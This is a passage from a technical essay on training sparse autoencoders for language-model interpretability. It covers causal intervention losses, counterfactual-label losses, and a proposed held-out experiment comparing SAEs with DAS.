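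This may partly explain why Karvonen's end-to-end SAEs score low on *RAVEL*. A sentence that mentions Paris seldom depends on the city's time zone, so an SAE can often omit that attribute without changing the output. Adding a squared-error term for later layers would discourage this omission if the model carries v forward, but the effect depends on the term's weight. Braun and colleagues found a direction with little effect on the output that an ordinary SAE represented faithfully but their SAE trained with the combined loss did not.

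### Rewarding the effect of an intervention

A loss could instead include interventions on the latents. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, tried this on small transformers trained on artificial languages whose generating rules are known. The three languages were matched brackets, arithmetic expressions with the operator written first, and simple English sentences.

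SAEs trained in the ordinary way found latents that followed the grammar closely. In the arithmetic language, one latent was active exactly when the sequence needed one more expression to be complete. Menon and colleagues fixed its value at zero and at both extremes while the model finished incomplete sequences. At every setting, the model added four expressions to a sequence that needed four, and the other examples were equally unaffected. A latent for adjectives in the English sentences also had essentially no effect on the parts of speech the model produced.

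To encourage latents with an effect, they added a causal term to the usual loss. It takes the latent vectors l₁ and l₂ of two tokens from the same sequence, mixes them with a random weight w between 0 and 1, and minimises the squared difference between

g(w l₁ + (1 − w) l₂) and w g(l₁) + (1 − w) g(l₂)

where g decodes the latents and runs the rest of the model to produce a score for each possible next token. If l₁ gives nouns a score of 4 and l₂ gives them 0, an equal mixture should give them 2. The second token is the one whose latents are closest to those of the first, which keeps the changes small.

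With this term, the English SAEs had latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs that changed the output as expected. Raising the adjective latent, for example, made nouns more likely to follow. But sentences quickly became ungrammatical as the effect grew, and the method found no such latents for the bracket and arithmetic languages.

Menon and colleagues attribute this pattern to the loss, which rewards latents whose effect on the output is close to linear. In their English grammar, the words that can follow an adjective, verb or adverb do not depend on the rest of the sentence, but the words that can follow a noun depend on whether it is a subject or an object. The model needs attention, a strongly non-linear operation, to work this out. It also needs attention to count brackets or unfinished expressions.

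The loss also doesn't require each latent to represent a separate variable. If g were exactly linear, the causal term would be zero for every dictionary, including one that combined two variables in each latent. The term mixes all the latents of two tokens, whereas an interchange intervention swaps some and leaves the rest. Menon and colleagues tested their latents by fixing their values, so their experiment doesn't measure how well the latents isolate a variable. It does show that a loss can give latents more influence on the output. Shi and colleagues likewise hold that strong claims about a feature require a measured change in behaviour after an intervention.

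### Adding counterfactual labels

The most direct remedy would be to train a dictionary on interchange interventions. One could reserve a group of latents for each of several named variables and minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λS + μ Σ CEᵥ

where S is the sparsity penalty and CEᵥ is the cross-entropy against the counterfactual label after swapping the latents reserved for variable v. With μ = 0, this is an ordinary SAE. As μ grows, the reserved latents increasingly serve the same purpose as a DAS subspace. A brief literature search turned up no paper from 2025 or 2026 that trains an SAE on counterfactual pairs or partial labels, but the search was too limited to show that none exists.

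A dictionary trained on the model's behaviour could score as well as DAS without being any more useful for finding variables that nobody had named. Thirty-two latents are enough to reproduce a 16-dimensional DAS subspace, with one latent for each positive and negative direction along 16 perpendicular axes. In an SAE with 65,536 latents, the other 65,504 could stay as they were.

Labelling a variable makes the dictionary more likely to separate it, but success on that variable is then weaker evidence that the method can discover unlabelled ones. Labels might still help with other variables that have the same problem. For example, training the dictionary to keep continent and country apart could also reduce absorption in other hierarchies. But the added loss could just as well take latents away from unlabelled variables.

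A compromise would be to train on pairs of related texts without naming the variables that differ. Menon and colleagues took their idea from research on images, where neighbouring video frames had helped to separate the factors that generate a scene. Most of these factors stay the same from one frame to the next, so a pair of frames provides information even if nobody labels what changed. For language models, two prompts that differ in one unknown respect could serve the same purpose, with a loss that favours dictionaries in which few latents differ between them. But small differences in wording can change several variables at once, so the experimenter's choice of pairs would still influence the result.

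### Testing on variables left out of training

An experiment could test whether labels improve the whole dictionary by training on some variables and testing on others. The tasks should be grouped into families, such as facts about cities, multiple-choice questions, arithmetic, spelling and sentences with two names, and each round of training would leave out one whole family. Leaving out only the continent variable would be a poor test, since a dictionary trained to separate countries has already learned much of what it needs to separate continents.

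For each round, researchers would train four kinds of SAE on the same general text, with equal width and the same number of active latents:

- with reconstruction loss only
- with reconstruction and output losses
- with reconstruction loss and an interchange loss for the training families
- with the same losses as in the third case, but with the counterfactual labels shuffled.

The shuffled labels control for any benefit of extra training on the task prompts. After training, the researchers would freeze every dictionary and fit a mask over its latents for each variable in the omitted family. As in *MIB*, labels for that family would therefore select latents but never change their directions. The researchers would train DAS and a neuron mask on the same labelled pairs.

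The main result would be the share of the gap to DAS that the new loss closes:

(new SAE − ordinary SAE) / (DAS − ordinary SAE)

Suppose the ordinary SAE scores 70 per cent and DAS scores 88 per cent, as they did for the answer's position on school science questions in Gemma-2. The table gives two hypothetical outcomes for the SAE with correct labels.

| Outcome | Score when the family is in training | Score when it is left out | Gap closed when it is left out |
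|---|---|---|---|
| The improvement generalises | 85 | 82 | 67% |
| The dictionary stores the named variables | 87 | 71 | 6% |

With about 1,200 test questions, a score near 70 per cent has a standard error of 1.3 points, small enough to easily distinguish a 12-point improvement from a one-point improvement on a single pair of dictionaries.

Differences between training runs could be larger than that sampling error. In *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026), 15 sparse dictionaries for the same model all steered it better than a random direction, but the differences between random seeds exceeded the effect under study. Reconstruction quality did not predict which dictionaries would steer well. Each of the four kinds of SAE would therefore need several seeds, and the comparison should use their average rather than the best run.

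An easier first step would be to run *MIB* on existing SAEs that differ only in whether they were trained with an output loss. This would show whether Karvonen's mixed *RAVEL* results extend to the answer position and other variables. The full experiment would still rely on variables people had named, because scoring an omitted family requires labels. But if the gains carried over to several unrelated families, it would be more plausible that they also extend to variables nobody has thought to test.
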